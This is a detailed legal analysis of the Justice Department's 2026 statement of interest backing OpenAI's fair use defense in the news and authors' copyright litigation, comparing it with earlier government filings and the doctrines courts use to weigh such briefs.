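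In May 2008 Davis ordered further briefing on whether making recordings available counts as distribution, the issue in Barker's case. In *United States of America's Notice Regarding the Court's Order for Further Briefing*, the department declined to address the question because it had nothing to do with statutory damages. Davis later ordered a new trial after concluding that he had instructed the jury incorrectly on that question. In 2012, after two more trials, an appeals court restored the original award and held it constitutional.

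The department's restraint in *Thomas* contrasts with its September 2026 filing. A constitutional challenge gives the United States a clear reason to appear, because a judge might otherwise strike down an act of Congress without hearing from anyone obliged to defend it. The Copyright Act does not need that defense in the OpenAI litigation. Bloomberg Law reported that the Chamber of Progress had requested help against large statutory damages. That request looks more ambitious in light of *Thomas*, because the department had defended such damages in court for years.

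The other common route is an amicus brief on appeal. In *A&M Records v. Napster*, the Justice Department told the Ninth Circuit how to read a 1992 law that protects some home recording from infringement suits. Its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* cited Section 517 as authority, though it was not a statement of interest. The Ninth Circuit held in 2001 that the law did not protect Napster's users. The court also rejected Napster's fair use defense, but the government had filed its brief to address the home recording law.

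### The Solicitor General's record on fair use

Government briefs in private copyright disputes are much more common in the Supreme Court. Samuelson's *The Solicitor General's Mixed Record of Success* (2024) covers all 31 copyright cases the Court agreed to hear over the previous forty years. The Solicitor General took part in 20, three as a party and 17 as an amicus. Before 2000, the office filed amicus briefs in only two of 11 private copyright cases, but it has taken part in all but two of the Court's copyright cases since then.

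The government had a fairly specific reason to appear in each of the two early cases. One concerned who owns a work made for hire, which the Copyright Office needs to know when it registers copyrights. The other concerned imported shampoo with copyrighted labels, and the government thought treaties committed the United States to letting copyright owners block such imports. It lost the argument in both cases. In the OpenAI litigation, the department has a general interest in the "proper interpretation" of the Copyright Act, which is less closely tied to anything a federal agency does.

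Samuelson found that the side the Solicitor General supported won 68% of the decided cases, close to the office's record in other fields. But the Court often ruled for that side for reasons other than the government's. In ten cases about the substance of copyright law, such as what it protects and when copying is lawful, only the government's brief in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* strongly persuaded a majority.

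The Justice Department now cites *Warhol* in support of OpenAI, but in 2022 it filed in that case in support of the photographer, Lynn Goldsmith. The Solicitor General focused on the magazine license and argued that giving a photograph a new meaning does not by itself make copying fair. The Supreme Court ruled for Goldsmith 7–2 in 2023 and also focused on that license. The department extends the same method when it urges Stein to judge training separately from outputs, but this time the method helps the party that did the copying.

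The department's use of *Google v. Oracle* is more awkward, because it now cites the decision in OpenAI's favor six years after opposing Google's fair use defense. In 2020 the Solicitor General supported Oracle, arguing that copyright protected the Java code and that Google's copying was not fair use. The Court assumed that the code was protected and ruled for Google on fair use, six to two. Samuelson counts this among the cases in which the government and the Court were furthest apart.

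The change is not improper. Government lawyers have to follow the law once the Supreme Court has ruled, and *Oracle* is one of the strongest precedents for anyone defending a new technology. But the change is a reason to doubt that the September 2026 filing represents the government's settled understanding of fair use, because the government sided with the copyright owner in its two most prominent recent fair use briefs.

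Samuelson's study suggests that this was typical. The Solicitor General has almost always supported broader copyright protection than the Court was willing to accept. Samuelson thinks one reason may be that Copyright Office lawyers have helped shape the Solicitor General's briefs this century. The September 2026 filing reportedly surprised the Copyright Office, so it may have reached a different conclusion partly because different people wrote it.

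The filing is also closer to the Supreme Court's usual approach than to the Solicitor General's. Samuelson found that the justices paid more attention than the government did to copyright's wider public purposes. In its brief to Stein, the Department of Justice begins its discussion of fair use with those purposes. It quotes the Supreme Court's statement in a 1975 decision that when new technology makes the Copyright Act ambiguous, courts should interpret the act in light of its basic aim of benefiting the public.

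The government had begun to move in this direction before September 2026. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies wanted to hold Cox, an internet provider, liable for its subscribers' piracy. According to the docket in *No. 24-171*, the Supreme Court invited the Solicitor General's views in November 2024 and received a brief the following May. The Solicitor General sided with Cox and urged the Court to take the case, which it did on June 30, 2025. *Cox* was about liability for other people's infringement, not fair use, but it makes the OpenAI filing look more like part of a change under the current administration than an isolated departure.

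### Statements in patent cases

The government has also been filing statements of interest in private patent disputes. In 2020, the Antitrust Division filed one in *Continental v. Avanci*, a Texas suit in which a car parts supplier accused patent owners of violating antitrust law through their licensing practices. In June 2025, the division and the Patent and Trademark Office filed a joint statement in *Radian v. Samsung*, also in Texas, on when a patent owner suffers the kind of irreparable harm that justifies an injunction before trial. Their argument favored patent owners, including those that license inventions without making products.

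These two cases show that the department was willing to advise trial judges on intellectual property before it turned to AI training, but they are too few to show how often it does so. The Patent and Trademark Office took part in the *Radian* statement, which concerned patents, whereas the Copyright Office had no visible part in the OpenAI filing.

That difference could affect how persuasive the briefs are. Samuelson cites research finding that the Supreme Court has followed the government's position in more than 90% of the patent cases in which the government filed as an amicus. The Court has been much less receptive to the government's views on the substance of copyright law, even when Copyright Office lawyers were involved. A trial judge may react differently, but the department has less of a reputation to draw on in copyright than in patent law.

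### Earlier fair use arguments in trial courts

The government had argued fair use at the trial level long before the OpenAI litigation, usually as a defendant accused of copying. In *Williams & Wilkins v. United States*, a medical publisher sued after two federal medical institutions photocopied journal articles. The government won on fair use in the Court of Claims in 1973, and the Supreme Court split evenly two years later, which left the ruling in place. In a later case over a postage stamp showing the Korean War Veterans Memorial, the government won on fair use at trial but lost on appeal in 2010.

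The government has also supported a private defendant. Scientific publishers sued several patent law firms in 2012 for copying journal articles while preparing patent applications. The Patent and Trademark Office intervened to defend the practice, and a Minnesota judge ruled the following year that one firm's copying was fair use. As in the OpenAI litigation, the government told a trial judge that private copying was lawful. But a ruling against the firms could have disrupted the patent office's own work, because applicants have to tell it about relevant earlier research.

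The department has no comparable stake in OpenAI's training. This may therefore be the first statement of interest to ask a trial judge to rule that a private party's copying is fair use when the government neither did the copying nor needed it for a federal program. None of the four earlier copyright statements did this. The two from 2006 concerned the distribution right, and the headings of the 2009 Google Books statement cover class actions and antitrust, not fair use.

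That is not enough to establish a first. Zapana's count is incomplete and ends around 2015, and the department's inconsistent names for these briefs make others hard to find. In Barker's case, the department called its brief a statement of interest, but Karas listed the United States as an amicus alongside EFF and the film industry's trade association. Someone searching judges' opinions for "statement of interest" could easily miss such a filing. Searching for Section 517 instead would bring in appellate briefs such as the one in *Napster*.

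An earlier statement of interest on fair use would be hardest to find in an old case. If the government filed a short brief in a small case, there might be no mention of it in a published opinion, especially if the parties settled, though a search of individual dockets might find it. A recent filing is less likely to have been missed, since many copyright lawyers and scholars follow fair use disputes. Calling the September 2026 filing the first known statement of interest on the merits of fair use would still require a more thorough search, and calling it the first ever would require records that may no longer be accessible.

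The comparison below includes the four earlier copyright statements and the government's main filings by other routes. The OpenAI filing stands out because it both addresses the merits of fair use in a trial court and supports the accused infringer.

| Case and filing | Court and stage | Issue | Side supported | Did the court invite it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Elektra v. Barker*, statement of interest, 2006 | Trial court, motion to dismiss | Whether sending files can count as distribution | Record companies | No, the department wrote to the judge first | Suit continued; judge did not reach EFF's argument |
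| *Fonovisa v. Alvarez*, statement of interest, 2006 | Trial court, motion to dismiss | Scope of the distribution right | Record companies | The judge's order mentions no invitation | Suit continued; judge left the issue open |
| *Authors Guild v. Google*, statements of interest, 2009 and 2010 | Trial court, approval of a class settlement | Class action rules, copyright and antitrust | Neither party; opposed the settlement as written | Judge set a filing date after the department wrote to him | Judge rejected the settlement in 2011 |
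| *Capitol Records v. Thomas*, intervention, 2007 | Trial court, after a verdict | Constitutionality of statutory damages | Record companies on this issue | No, the department asked to intervene | Appeals court upheld the award in 2012 |
| *Google v. Oracle*, amicus brief, 2020 | Supreme Court, merits | Protection of software and fair use | Oracle, the copyright owner | Only at the earlier petition stage | Google won on fair use |
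| *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, amicus brief, 2022 | Supreme Court, merits | First fair use factor | Goldsmith, the copyright owner | No | Goldsmith won |
| *Cox v. Sony*, amicus brief, 2025 | Supreme Court, petition for review | Liability for subscribers' infringement | Cox, the accused infringer | Yes | Court agreed to hear the case |
| OpenAI litigation, statement of interest, 2026 | Trial court, three days before summary judgment motions | Fair use in AI training | OpenAI, the accused infringer | No | No ruling by early December 2026 |

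## How much weight courts give statements of interest

A statement of interest binds no one in an ordinary private suit. The parties can argue against it, and the judge can disagree with it as freely as with any other brief. Section 517 sets no standard for how much weight a statement should get, so judges have worked out their own practice, which Bartholomew found varies by topic and by judge. Courts give the government's views the most weight on foreign policy and the least on the meaning of a statute or the facts of the case.

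Deference is the extra weight a court gives a view because of who holds it, beyond the strength of its reasoning. A judge who agrees with the Justice Department's brief because its argument is convincing is not deferring to the department.

### Foreign policy, immunity and treaties

Deference to government filings in private suits began with claims against foreign sovereigns. In *Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon* (1812), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the executive branch's suggestion that American courts had no jurisdiction over a French warship in the port of Philadelphia. Courts kept accepting such suggestions for more than 150 years. Until 1952, the State Department asked for immunity whenever someone sued a friendly government. It then limited immunity to suits over a government's public acts, and courts followed that policy. But diplomatic considerations sometimes influenced the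 requests, and the standards became unclear. In 1976 Congress passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which set rules for immunity and gave judges the main responsibility for applying them.

The leading decision on what remains of the executive's role is *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004). Maria Altmann, who had escaped from Austria after the Nazis took over, sued the country in California decades later for six Gustav Klimt paintings that had belonged to her uncle. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the 1976 act applied to events in the 1940s. The Justice Department argued that it did not. In its brief, the department cited a "substantial interest in the proper construction" of the act, warned of harm to foreign relations, and claimed a "unique perspective" on immunity before 1976, when the executive branch had made most immunity decisions.

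The government lost, six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens called the issue a "pure question of statutory construction" and wrote, in a passage Bartholomew quotes, that the executive's views on such a question "merit no special deference". Few statutes seem closer to the executive branch's own experience, so the ruling is strong authority against deferring on statutes further from it. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, noted problems with the government's proposal to exclude property seizures from before about 1976, including that it could give immunity to some entities that would not have expected any before the act.

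Stevens added that the State Department could still file statements suggesting that a court decline jurisdiction in a particular case, and that such a statement "might well be entitled to deference" as the executive's considered judgment on foreign policy. A few weeks later, in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*, the Court wrote in a footnote that there is a strong argument for giving "serious weight" to the executive's view of a case's impact on foreign policy. The remark was dicta, and neither opinion specified how much weight courts should give.

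The distinction makes sense because the executive branch conducts foreign relations, so it knows more than a judge does about how another country will react to a lawsuit. It has no similar advantage in interpreting an act of Congress, even one about foreign countries.

In *Whiteman v. Dorotheum GMBH & Co. KG* (2005), a case from Judge Stein's own district, the Second Circuit took up the question that *Altmann* and *Sosa* had left open. The Second Circuit's decisions bind Judge Stein. A proposed class of Austrian Jews and their heirs sued Austria over property taken from them between 1938 and 1945. The US and Austria had agreed in 2001 to create a $210 million compensation fund. Victims had submitted about 20,000 claims, but the fund could not pay anyone until all the pending suits were over, and this was the last one. In a statement of interest, the US government urged the court to dismiss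 it.

The court dismissed the claims against Austria in deference to the government's stated foreign policy interests, relying on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some decisions to the elected branches. But it described narrow conditions for this deference: the President had used an established power to make agreements about these very claims, the agreement had created another forum for them that the government considered better than litigation, and the lawsuit was substantially undermining the policy behind the agreement.

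The government had also argued that the 1976 act gave American courts no jurisdiction over the case. The Second Circuit called this argument complex and important and did not decide it. So even in one of the most deferential decisions on a statement of interest, the court deferred to the government's judgment about diplomacy, not to its reading of the statute.

Judge Chester Straub dissented. According to the majority, he thought the dismissal gave Austria something it had failed to get in negotiations with Washington, and he would have sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether deference was justified. The history gives his objection some force. When the government first filed its statement, it did not ask the trial judge to treat its foreign policy interests as "an independent legal basis for dismissal". It dropped that qualification only after *Altmann*. The Eleventh Circuit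 had cited a similar qualification in an agreement with Germany when it refused to apply the political question doctrine to a claim against German banks, though it dismissed the claim on another ground.

An earlier Second Circuit decision, *Kadic v. Karadzic* (1995), describes the more usual treatment. Courts give "respectful consideration" to the executive's views on whether a suit raises a political question, but those views do not necessarily prevent a court from hearing the case.

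*Samantar v. Yousuf* shows that, even in foreign affairs, courts give the government's views less weight as a question becomes more legal. Members of Somalia's Isaaq clan sued Mohamed Ali Samantar, a former senior official who had moved to the United States, over torture and killings by forces under his command. In the U.S. Supreme Court's 2010 case, the government supported the plaintiffs as an amicus. The Court held that the 1976 act protects foreign states, not individual officials. According to Stewart (2011), in *The Future of Foreign Official Immunity*, the Court saw no reason to think that Congress had meant to end the State Department's traditional role in deciding officials' immunity.

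After the case went back to the lower courts, the State Department determined that Samantar was not immune. The Fourth Circuit agreed but refused to give the executive branch the absolute deference it claimed, as Just Security reported. According to Justia's summary of *Yousuf v. Samantar* (2012), the court deferred to the State Department on immunity that comes with an office, such as head of state. On immunity for an official's acts, it gave the department's view "substantial weight" but did not treat it as controlling. Deciding whether torture can count as an official act is closer to a judge's ordinary work than knowing who leads another country, which is part of diplomacy.

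Treaties are a partial exception to the rule about legal texts. Bartholomew cites Supreme Court decisions giving "great weight" to the government's reading of treaty terms. The government negotiates treaties, so it has direct knowledge of what the parties meant that it doesn't have for statutes, which Congress writes.

Bartholomew also writes that courts generally give statements of interest "respect", citing *Abelesz v. Erste Group Bank*, a 2012 Seventh Circuit decision. That case involved Holocaust-era claims against an Austrian bank, so, like *Whiteman*, it is of little help in predicting how courts will treat statements about domestic statutes. "Respect" is also vague, since a judge can use it to mean anything from real deference to ordinary politeness toward another branch of government.

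### What agencies get when they interpret statutes

Courts have often given agencies' readings of statutes more weight than the Supreme Court gave the executive branch's reading in *Altmann*. The oldest modern rule for weighing those readings comes from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). Under *Skidmore*, the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent over time (Zaic 2026).

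*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies much more deference. If a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was permissible, the court generally had to accept it, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. But the agency usually had to act with some formality to get this deference. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Labor Department opinion letter about when employers can make workers use up their compensatory time off. The Court held that opinion letters, manuals and enforcement guidelines do not qualify for *Chevron* deference. They are "entitled to respect" under *Skidmore*, but only to the extent that they are persuasive, and the Court found the Labor Department's letter unpersuasive.

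On June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now find the single "best" reading of a statute, whether or not it is ambiguous, as Jacobi and Mickel put it. They think the decision revives *Skidmore* as the way to weigh agency views. The law firm Benesch notes that the Court did not specifically address the ruling's effect on *Skidmore*.

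There is also some disagreement about what *Skidmore* requires. McGinnis and Pillari (2026) distinguish a "deferential" version, which gives an agency's expertise more weight than the agency's arguments deserve, from an "educational" version, in which judges learn from the agency but decide for themselves. They argue that only the educational version is compatible with *Loper Bright*, calling expertise "a source of illumination, not authority". If they are right, respect under *Skidmore* hardly differs from the attention a judge should give any well-informed brief.

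A separate rule covers an agency's interpretation of its own regulations. Under *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), courts had to accept that interpretation unless it was "plainly erroneous or inconsistent" with the regulation, according to K&L Gates' *Quick Guide to Agency Deference Caselaw* (2024). In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept this rule but narrowed it. Courts now defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried all the usual tools of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, reflect the agency's official position and draw on its expertise, and it cannot be just a convenient position for a lawsuit.

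*Kisor* may not remain good law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief in *Beaird v. United States* asking the Supreme Court to overrule both *Kisor* and *Auer* as incompatible with *Loper Bright*, though it accepted *Skidmore* respect. Even if *Kisor* survives, it helps only when a statement of interest interprets a regulation.

None of these decisions was about a Justice Department brief in a private suit. *Loper Bright* interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs challenges to agency action, and a judge who reads a statement of interest is not reviewing agency action. *Altmann*, which rejected special deference twenty years before *Loper Bright*, is therefore the more direct authority. The newer decision matters mainly because it weakens any argument for an exception. If courts no longer defer to an ambiguous statute's interpretation by an agency with power to write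 binding rules, they should not give more deference to a department lawyer's brief.

### Whether the Justice Department earns *Skidmore* weight

Bartholomew argues that the department's views on antitrust law do not deserve even *Skidmore* deference, because the department, unlike the Federal Trade Commission, "is not an administrative agency". That conclusion is right for many statutes, but the reason is too broad.

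In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Christensen*, Justice Antonin Scalia described *Skidmore* deference as special respect for "the expert agency responsible for administering the statute". The Justice Department enforces the antitrust laws, but so do the FTC, the states and private plaintiffs, and Congress left judges to work out much of those laws' meaning. Under Scalia's description, the department would struggle to show that it administers them.

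But the department does administer some statutes, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act, under which it writes regulations. Scalia's own opinion also cites *INS v. Aguirre-Aguirre*, a 1999 immigration decision, as an example of *Chevron* deference, then the strongest form available, to an agency's rulings in individual cases. The immigration officials in that case worked for the Justice Department, so whether the department's views receive deference has to depend on the statute.

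Breyer (2000), dissenting in *Christensen*, gave a different description from Scalia's. He wrote that courts can pay particular attention to an expert agency's views when they represent "specialized experience", even if Congress has not given the agency power to make law on the subject. On Breyer's account, a judge could reasonably give some weight to the Antitrust Division's views on market competition because of its long experience, but that reasoning would not cover a subject the department seldom handles.

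To support the claim, Bartholomew cites *Alaska v. Federal Subsistence Board*, a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision that addresses a different problem. The court refused both *Chevron* and *Skidmore* deference to litigation positions "unmoored from any official agency interpretation". That rule would apply equally to an FTC lawyer and a Justice Department lawyer who made up a new theory for a brief. It would not necessarily apply to a department statement that repeated an interpretation already in the department's regulations.

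The *Alaska* rule is a stronger objection to most statements of interest than the department's status is. Hubbard's *Deference to Agency Statutory Interpretations First Advanced in Litigation* gives the example of a tax suit in which the Internal Revenue Service asks a court to defer to its reading of an ambiguous statute. If the IRS first announced that reading in the lawsuit, the taxpayer's opponent would also be seeking to determine what the statute means. A statement of interest is less self-serving because the United States is not a party. But the department may still have written its interpretation for one case, without public comment or a record of how it reached its view.

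Some statements also fall short on consistency, one of the *Skidmore* factors. In *Markson v. CRST International*, a California case, the defendants told the judge in August 2022 that he owed the department's statement no deference. Bartholomew quotes them as saying that "the only thing that has changed" was the department's policy preferences. This objection matters even if a judge does not apply *Skidmore*, because when a department changes its reading of a statute after an election and Congress has not changed the statute, the department's expertise is probably not the reason.

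### The airport kiosk cases

Two California lawsuits over airport check-in kiosks show that a statement of interest can be on the winning side without getting formal deference. Blind travelers sued United Airlines and JetBlue under state law because they could not use the airlines' kiosks, and the JetBlue suit also covered the airline's website. The airlines argued that federal law preempted, or displaced, the state laws behind these claims.

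After a February 2011 hearing in the United case, the U.S. District Court asked the federal government and the Department of Transportation for their views. The government replied with a statement of interest supporting United on three theories of preemption. The judge thanked the government and dismissed the suit on April 25. The law firm Holland & Knight called the statement "central to the court's analysis" in *California District Court Holds Claims by Blind Individuals Involving Automated Check-In Kiosks* (2011).

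According to the U.S. District Court's order in *Foley v. JetBlue*, JetBlue adopted the arguments in the government's statement of interest and asked for *Chevron* deference on one theory of preemption and *Auer* deference on another. The plaintiffs replied that the government was wrong because kiosks and websites are not airline "services". Judge Joseph Spero refused *Chevron* deference. In a line that Bartholomew quotes, he wrote that a statement of interest is "not the type of formal agency interpretation" that qualifies.

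JetBlue won even though the government's brief had no special legal status. According to LFLegal's *Court Rules in Favor of JetBlue* (2011), Spero dismissed the case on August 3, 2011, on the ground that federal airline regulations displaced the travelers' rights under California law.

These were favorable conditions for a statement of interest because the government had expertise in the regulations in question, which the Department of Transportation had written. In the United case, the judge had also asked for help before deciding. That case is decent evidence that a statement helped shape a decision, while the JetBlue case shows only that the judge and the government agreed.

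### Facts and procedure

Courts do not defer to the government on what happened between the parties. According to Bartholomew, courts should give a statement no weight where it contradicts the facts of a case or its procedural posture. Judges reviewing an agency's own decision often defer to its findings of fact, but the department makes no such findings in a private suit.

At summary judgment, the judge relies on the evidence in the record, such as sworn testimony, documents and expert reports. A lawyer's assertion in a brief is not evidence, even if the lawyer works for the Justice Department. If the department tells a judge that a product rarely causes harm, the judge still needs admissible evidence of how often it does.

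The government can sometimes supply evidence. In *Whiteman*, it submitted a sworn declaration from Stuart Eizenstat, the deputy Treasury secretary who had co-chaired the negotiations with Austria, and the Second Circuit relied on it for much of its account of how the compensation fund came about. Bartholomew also acknowledges that some antitrust statements give judges information they could not otherwise get, such as the details of an earlier settlement with the government. A statement is probably most useful when it provides information that neither party can easily supply.

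The department can tell judges little about procedure that they do not already know. It has filed statements in antitrust cases about jury instructions, whether a plaintiff has the right to sue, and whether a complaint contains enough detail, all issues that trial judges decide constantly. The department can cite relevant cases, but so can anyone else, and enforcing antitrust law does not make it an authority on civil procedure.

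### How judges have handled antitrust statements

Judges' responses to antitrust statements range from outright rejection to silence, as Bartholomew found.

Bartholomew cites two cases, *Deslandes* and *LSP Transmission*, as examples of judges rejecting the contents of statements. In both, the court refused to consider the statement at all, so neither shows a judge disagreeing with the department about antitrust law. In *Deslandes*, Judge Jorge Alonso said that he "cannot have too much information" but denied the department's motion. He objected to the executive branch's role in the case, citing the separation of powers and the need to protect judicial independence.

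The FTC's suit against Qualcomm is a better example of disagreement. The department asked the trial judge to hold a hearing on remedies if she found Qualcomm liable. She did find it liable, but refused the request. The department then filed an amicus brief on appeal, and in 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Qualcomm. A count of the department's successes could therefore include this case as a loss in the trial court or a win overall.

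In *Railway Industry Employee No-Poach Antitrust Litigation* (2019), the judge first decided to let the suit continue, then wrote that her decision "is supported by" the department's statement. A judge who has already reached a result may cite a government brief as extra reassurance. The department's statement might also have persuaded her earlier, but her opinion does not establish that.

Other judges have revealed even less about how much weight they gave a statement. In *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders*, a case about the football team's move, the judge cited the department's statement without comment. The judge in *Seaman v. Duke University* did not mention the one filed in that case.

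In *New York v. Deutsche Telekom*, a group of states sued in the Southern District of New York to stop the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint. The department filed a statement of interest, and several states filed more briefs in response. The states that sued lost in 2020 after a full trial on the merger's likely effects, so the result alone doesn't show how much the statement affected the decision.

Some judges pay more attention to a brief because the government filed it. Judge Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in California, said she "would feel differently" about a request to file a statement if it came from a government antitrust agency rather than a private organization. This may only mean that she would be more willing to read it. Extra attention helps, especially when dozens of outsiders want to be heard, but it is not deference to the government's conclusion.

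### Counting wins

Bartholomew gives the only outcome figures available for antitrust statements. Judges' decisions matched the department's position in 46.34% of cases, went against it in 14.63%, and did neither in 39.02%. These percentages correspond to 19, 6 and 16 cases out of 41, which is close to the article's other totals.

The chart also appears to divide the 19 matching decisions by whether the judge cited the statement, with 7 in one group and 12 in the other. It is hard to tell which group is which, but either way, the judge agreed with the department without citing its statement in at least 7 of the 19 (37%).

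The success rate depends heavily on the method of counting. The department's rate rises from 46% to 76% if only the 25 cases with a clear result are included. The department's own method gives a higher rate still, 12 successes out of 12. By October 2019, it claimed to have prevailed in seven matters during Makan Delrahim's time as head of the Antitrust Division, lost none, and "successfully avoided a negative outcome" in five. The last category can include cases in which a judge ruled on other grounds and never addressed the argument the department opposed.

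Bartholomew rightly warns that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. But the article later refers to the department's "increasing success rates" without giving rates for different years. It also reports that every patent licensing case came out the way the department wanted, while acknowledging that there were few. No comparable count appears to exist for statements filed after 2022 or for those in copyright cases. There are too few statements in copyright cases to produce a meaningful rate.

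The Solicitor General's record in the Supreme Court is easier to measure. Samuelson's study of copyright cases found a 68% success rate there, but that rate is a poor guide to how much weight trial courts give statements of interest.

The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases because they raise important legal questions, and it often asks for the Solicitor General's views before deciding whether to take one. The Solicitor General's office appears regularly before the same justices, so it has good reason to protect its reputation by avoiding weak arguments. A statement of interest, by contrast, can come from a department lawyer whom the trial judge has never met and may never see again.

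Supreme Court justices can also change the law, while a trial judge has to follow existing precedents, whatever the government thinks of them. Many trial court cases settle before the judge reaches the issue in the department's brief, and others may be decided on their facts. Even in the Supreme Court, the 68% figure overstates how often the Solicitor General's arguments persuaded the justices, because they often ruled for the same side for other reasons.

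### Agreement is not influence

The department chooses which cases to enter, and it may choose ones in which its side already has the better argument. A high success rate could then reflect the choice of cases rather than persuasive briefs. The statements' influence depends on how many cases would have come out differently without them.

Suppose two departments each file statements in 20 cases. The first prefers cases its side is likely to win, while the second prefers difficult ones.

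| Invented example | Cases | Wins if it had stayed out | Wins after filing | Success rate | Results changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Picks likely winners** | 20 | 15 | 16 | 80% | 1 |
| **Picks difficult cases** | 20 | 4 | 9 | 45% | 5 |

The first department has a much higher success rate but changed only one result, while the second changed five despite losing most of its cases. In real life, nobody can observe the "stayed out" column, because each case happens only once. A researcher with only the success rates would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first department had more influence.

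A researcher could try to get around this by comparing cases in which the department filed with similar cases in which it did not, but the department's reasons for filing may also affect who wins. For example, it might choose cases with unusually clear legal questions or especially capable lawyers on the side it supports. The researcher would have to account for these differences with only a few dozen cases.

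The judge's reasoning is often better evidence of a statement's influence than the result. The influence is clear in *Whiteman* because the court expressly dismissed the claims in deference to the government. An opinion that adopts an argument found only in the department's statement would also be good evidence. If a party made the same argument, as in many of the antitrust cases, the judge could have taken it from either brief. A judge may also borrow an idea from a statement without citing it, so the lack of a citation does not prove that the statement had no effect.

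Statements can also have effects that don't show up in a count of rulings. Zapana writes that a statement can be a "game changer" for litigants because it presents the federal government's formal position. A defendant who learns that the government supports the plaintiff might offer a better settlement, and the judge would then never rule on the issue. Such a case could be among the 39% in Bartholomew's figures that went neither way.

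A filing can also affect a different case many years later. In 2002, the department filed an amicus brief in a case against Microsoft in a Washington trial court, arguing that states "do not stand on equal footing" with the United States in enforcing federal antitrust law. In 2021, a judge in the same court cited that brief when he dismissed a large group of states' antitrust suit against Facebook because it was filed too late. He treated the federal government's claims differently. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2023. A study that matched each filing only with the result of its own case would have missed this effect.

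## The dispute over the filing's weight in the OpenAI case

The New York Times and the other news plaintiffs have asked Judge Stein to give the Justice Department's September 2026 filing "no weight at all". They made the request in a 21-page response on September 28, which the book authors did not join. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court* (2026), the publishers object that the department filed before the parties had submitted their evidence, did not engage with the Copyright Office's report on AI training, departed from the White House's own policy framework, and addressed a question that Stein has to decide for himself.

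These are mostly reasons not to defer to the department. They don't show that its legal arguments are wrong, and Stein can adopt a convincing argument from any brief.

### Checking the publishers' objections

The publishers are right that the department filed without seeing the parties' evidence. It could have waited until October 30, the deadline for amicus briefs, and studied that evidence for eight weeks. This matters most for the department's claim that "at most a very small fraction of outputs" would reveal protected material, because Stein needs evidence to decide how often ChatGPT reproduces an article. It matters less for whether competition from non-infringing books counts as a harm under factor four, which he can decide without evidence.

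The objection about the Copyright Office is only partly accurate. The Department of Justice did reply to the Office's report, briefly, in a footnote. It cited the report's page on market dilution, accused the Register of Copyrights of "threadbare reasoning", and argued that the Register had ignored the case law on analyzing each use separately and on which market effects count. But the department did not address the Office's warning about copying from pirate sources, or its finding that training is less transformative when a model's output occupies the same market as the works it trained on.

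The publishers also say the department departed from the White House's March 2026 framework, which encouraged licensing. But the department mentioned that part of the framework, and there is no contradiction, because someone can want licensing to be easier and still think that training does not require a license.

A group of House Democrats makes a better version of this objection, asking why the department got involved when the administration had previously supported letting the courts decide whether training is fair use, as Fischer reported in November. The filing is compatible with that position because Stein still makes the decision. But the department quoted the framework's view that training "does not violate copyright laws" without mentioning that the framework also supported leaving the issue to the courts.

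The department never asks Judge Stein to defer to its reading of the Copyright Act, though the publishers argue against deference. Their argument would be useful if OpenAI asked him to defer.

The publishers also argue that license fees are small compared with what AI developers spend, and that licenses already exist. This is a reasonable point about OpenAI, but a weaker answer to the department's worry about smaller developers, because a startup may not be able to afford the fees that OpenAI can. Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, has called the government's argument muddled, according to Fischer and Flynn, who note that it does not address whether licensing is feasible.

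### The case for giving it weight

OpenAI has used the filing as publicity. Its October 30 post, "Fair use benefits everyone", collects favorable excerpts and lists the government alongside a venture capital firm and a comedian. Rijo found that the post does not mention any brief supporting the news publishers. It quotes Matthew Sag, who filed in support of neither party, but not the Wikimedia Foundation, which was also neutral and less favorable to OpenAI.

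The selection gives a misleading impression of outside opinion. In *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Albanese (2026) counted 52 briefs filed by the deadline: 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. The plaintiffs had exactly half, just short of the majority that the Copyright Alliance reported.

A more serious argument for giving the brief weight is that it states a national position. Only the executive branch can tell Stein what the United States government wants, and the brief agrees with the White House's view in March that training is lawful. It was also filed under the name of the Associate Attorney General, the department's third-ranking official, so it is hard to dismiss as one lawyer's opinion. Several fair use advocates told the news outlet NOTUS that the filing could be a watershed (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

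Edward Lee, whose article the department cited against market dilution, had already urged Congress and the courts to consider the national interest. In Senate testimony in July 2025, Lee pointed to President Trump's executive order on AI leadership and to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lee concluded that the national priority "counsels caution", which is a reason for Stein not to rule broadly either for or against AI training.

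The brief states an official position, but not necessarily a carefully considered one. It shows that senior officials agreed on a conclusion, but it does not describe any study of the licensing market or any consultation with the agencies that work on copyright.

Some people who agree with the department's conclusion doubt that its support will help. In Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees that training is fair use and thinks that a contrary ruling would endanger search engines, book scanning, and text and data mining research. But he argues that the department has lost the "presumption of regularity", judges' usual assumption that government officials act properly, by filing bad briefs in other cases. This criticism matters more for the brief's statements about national security, which Stein cannot easily check, than for the precedents it cites,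 which he can look up himself.

### How the department made its decision

The Associate Attorney General and the head of the Civil Division are political appointees, and the lawyer who signed for them works in the Associate Attorney General's office. Fischer and Flynn, citing unnamed sources, report that the filing surprised the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office. Both offices declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond. Fischer and Flynn call the lack of coordination notable but not shocking, and compare it to the department's settlement with Live Nation and Ticketmaster earlier in 2026, which career attorneys on the case reportedly learned about at the same time as the court.

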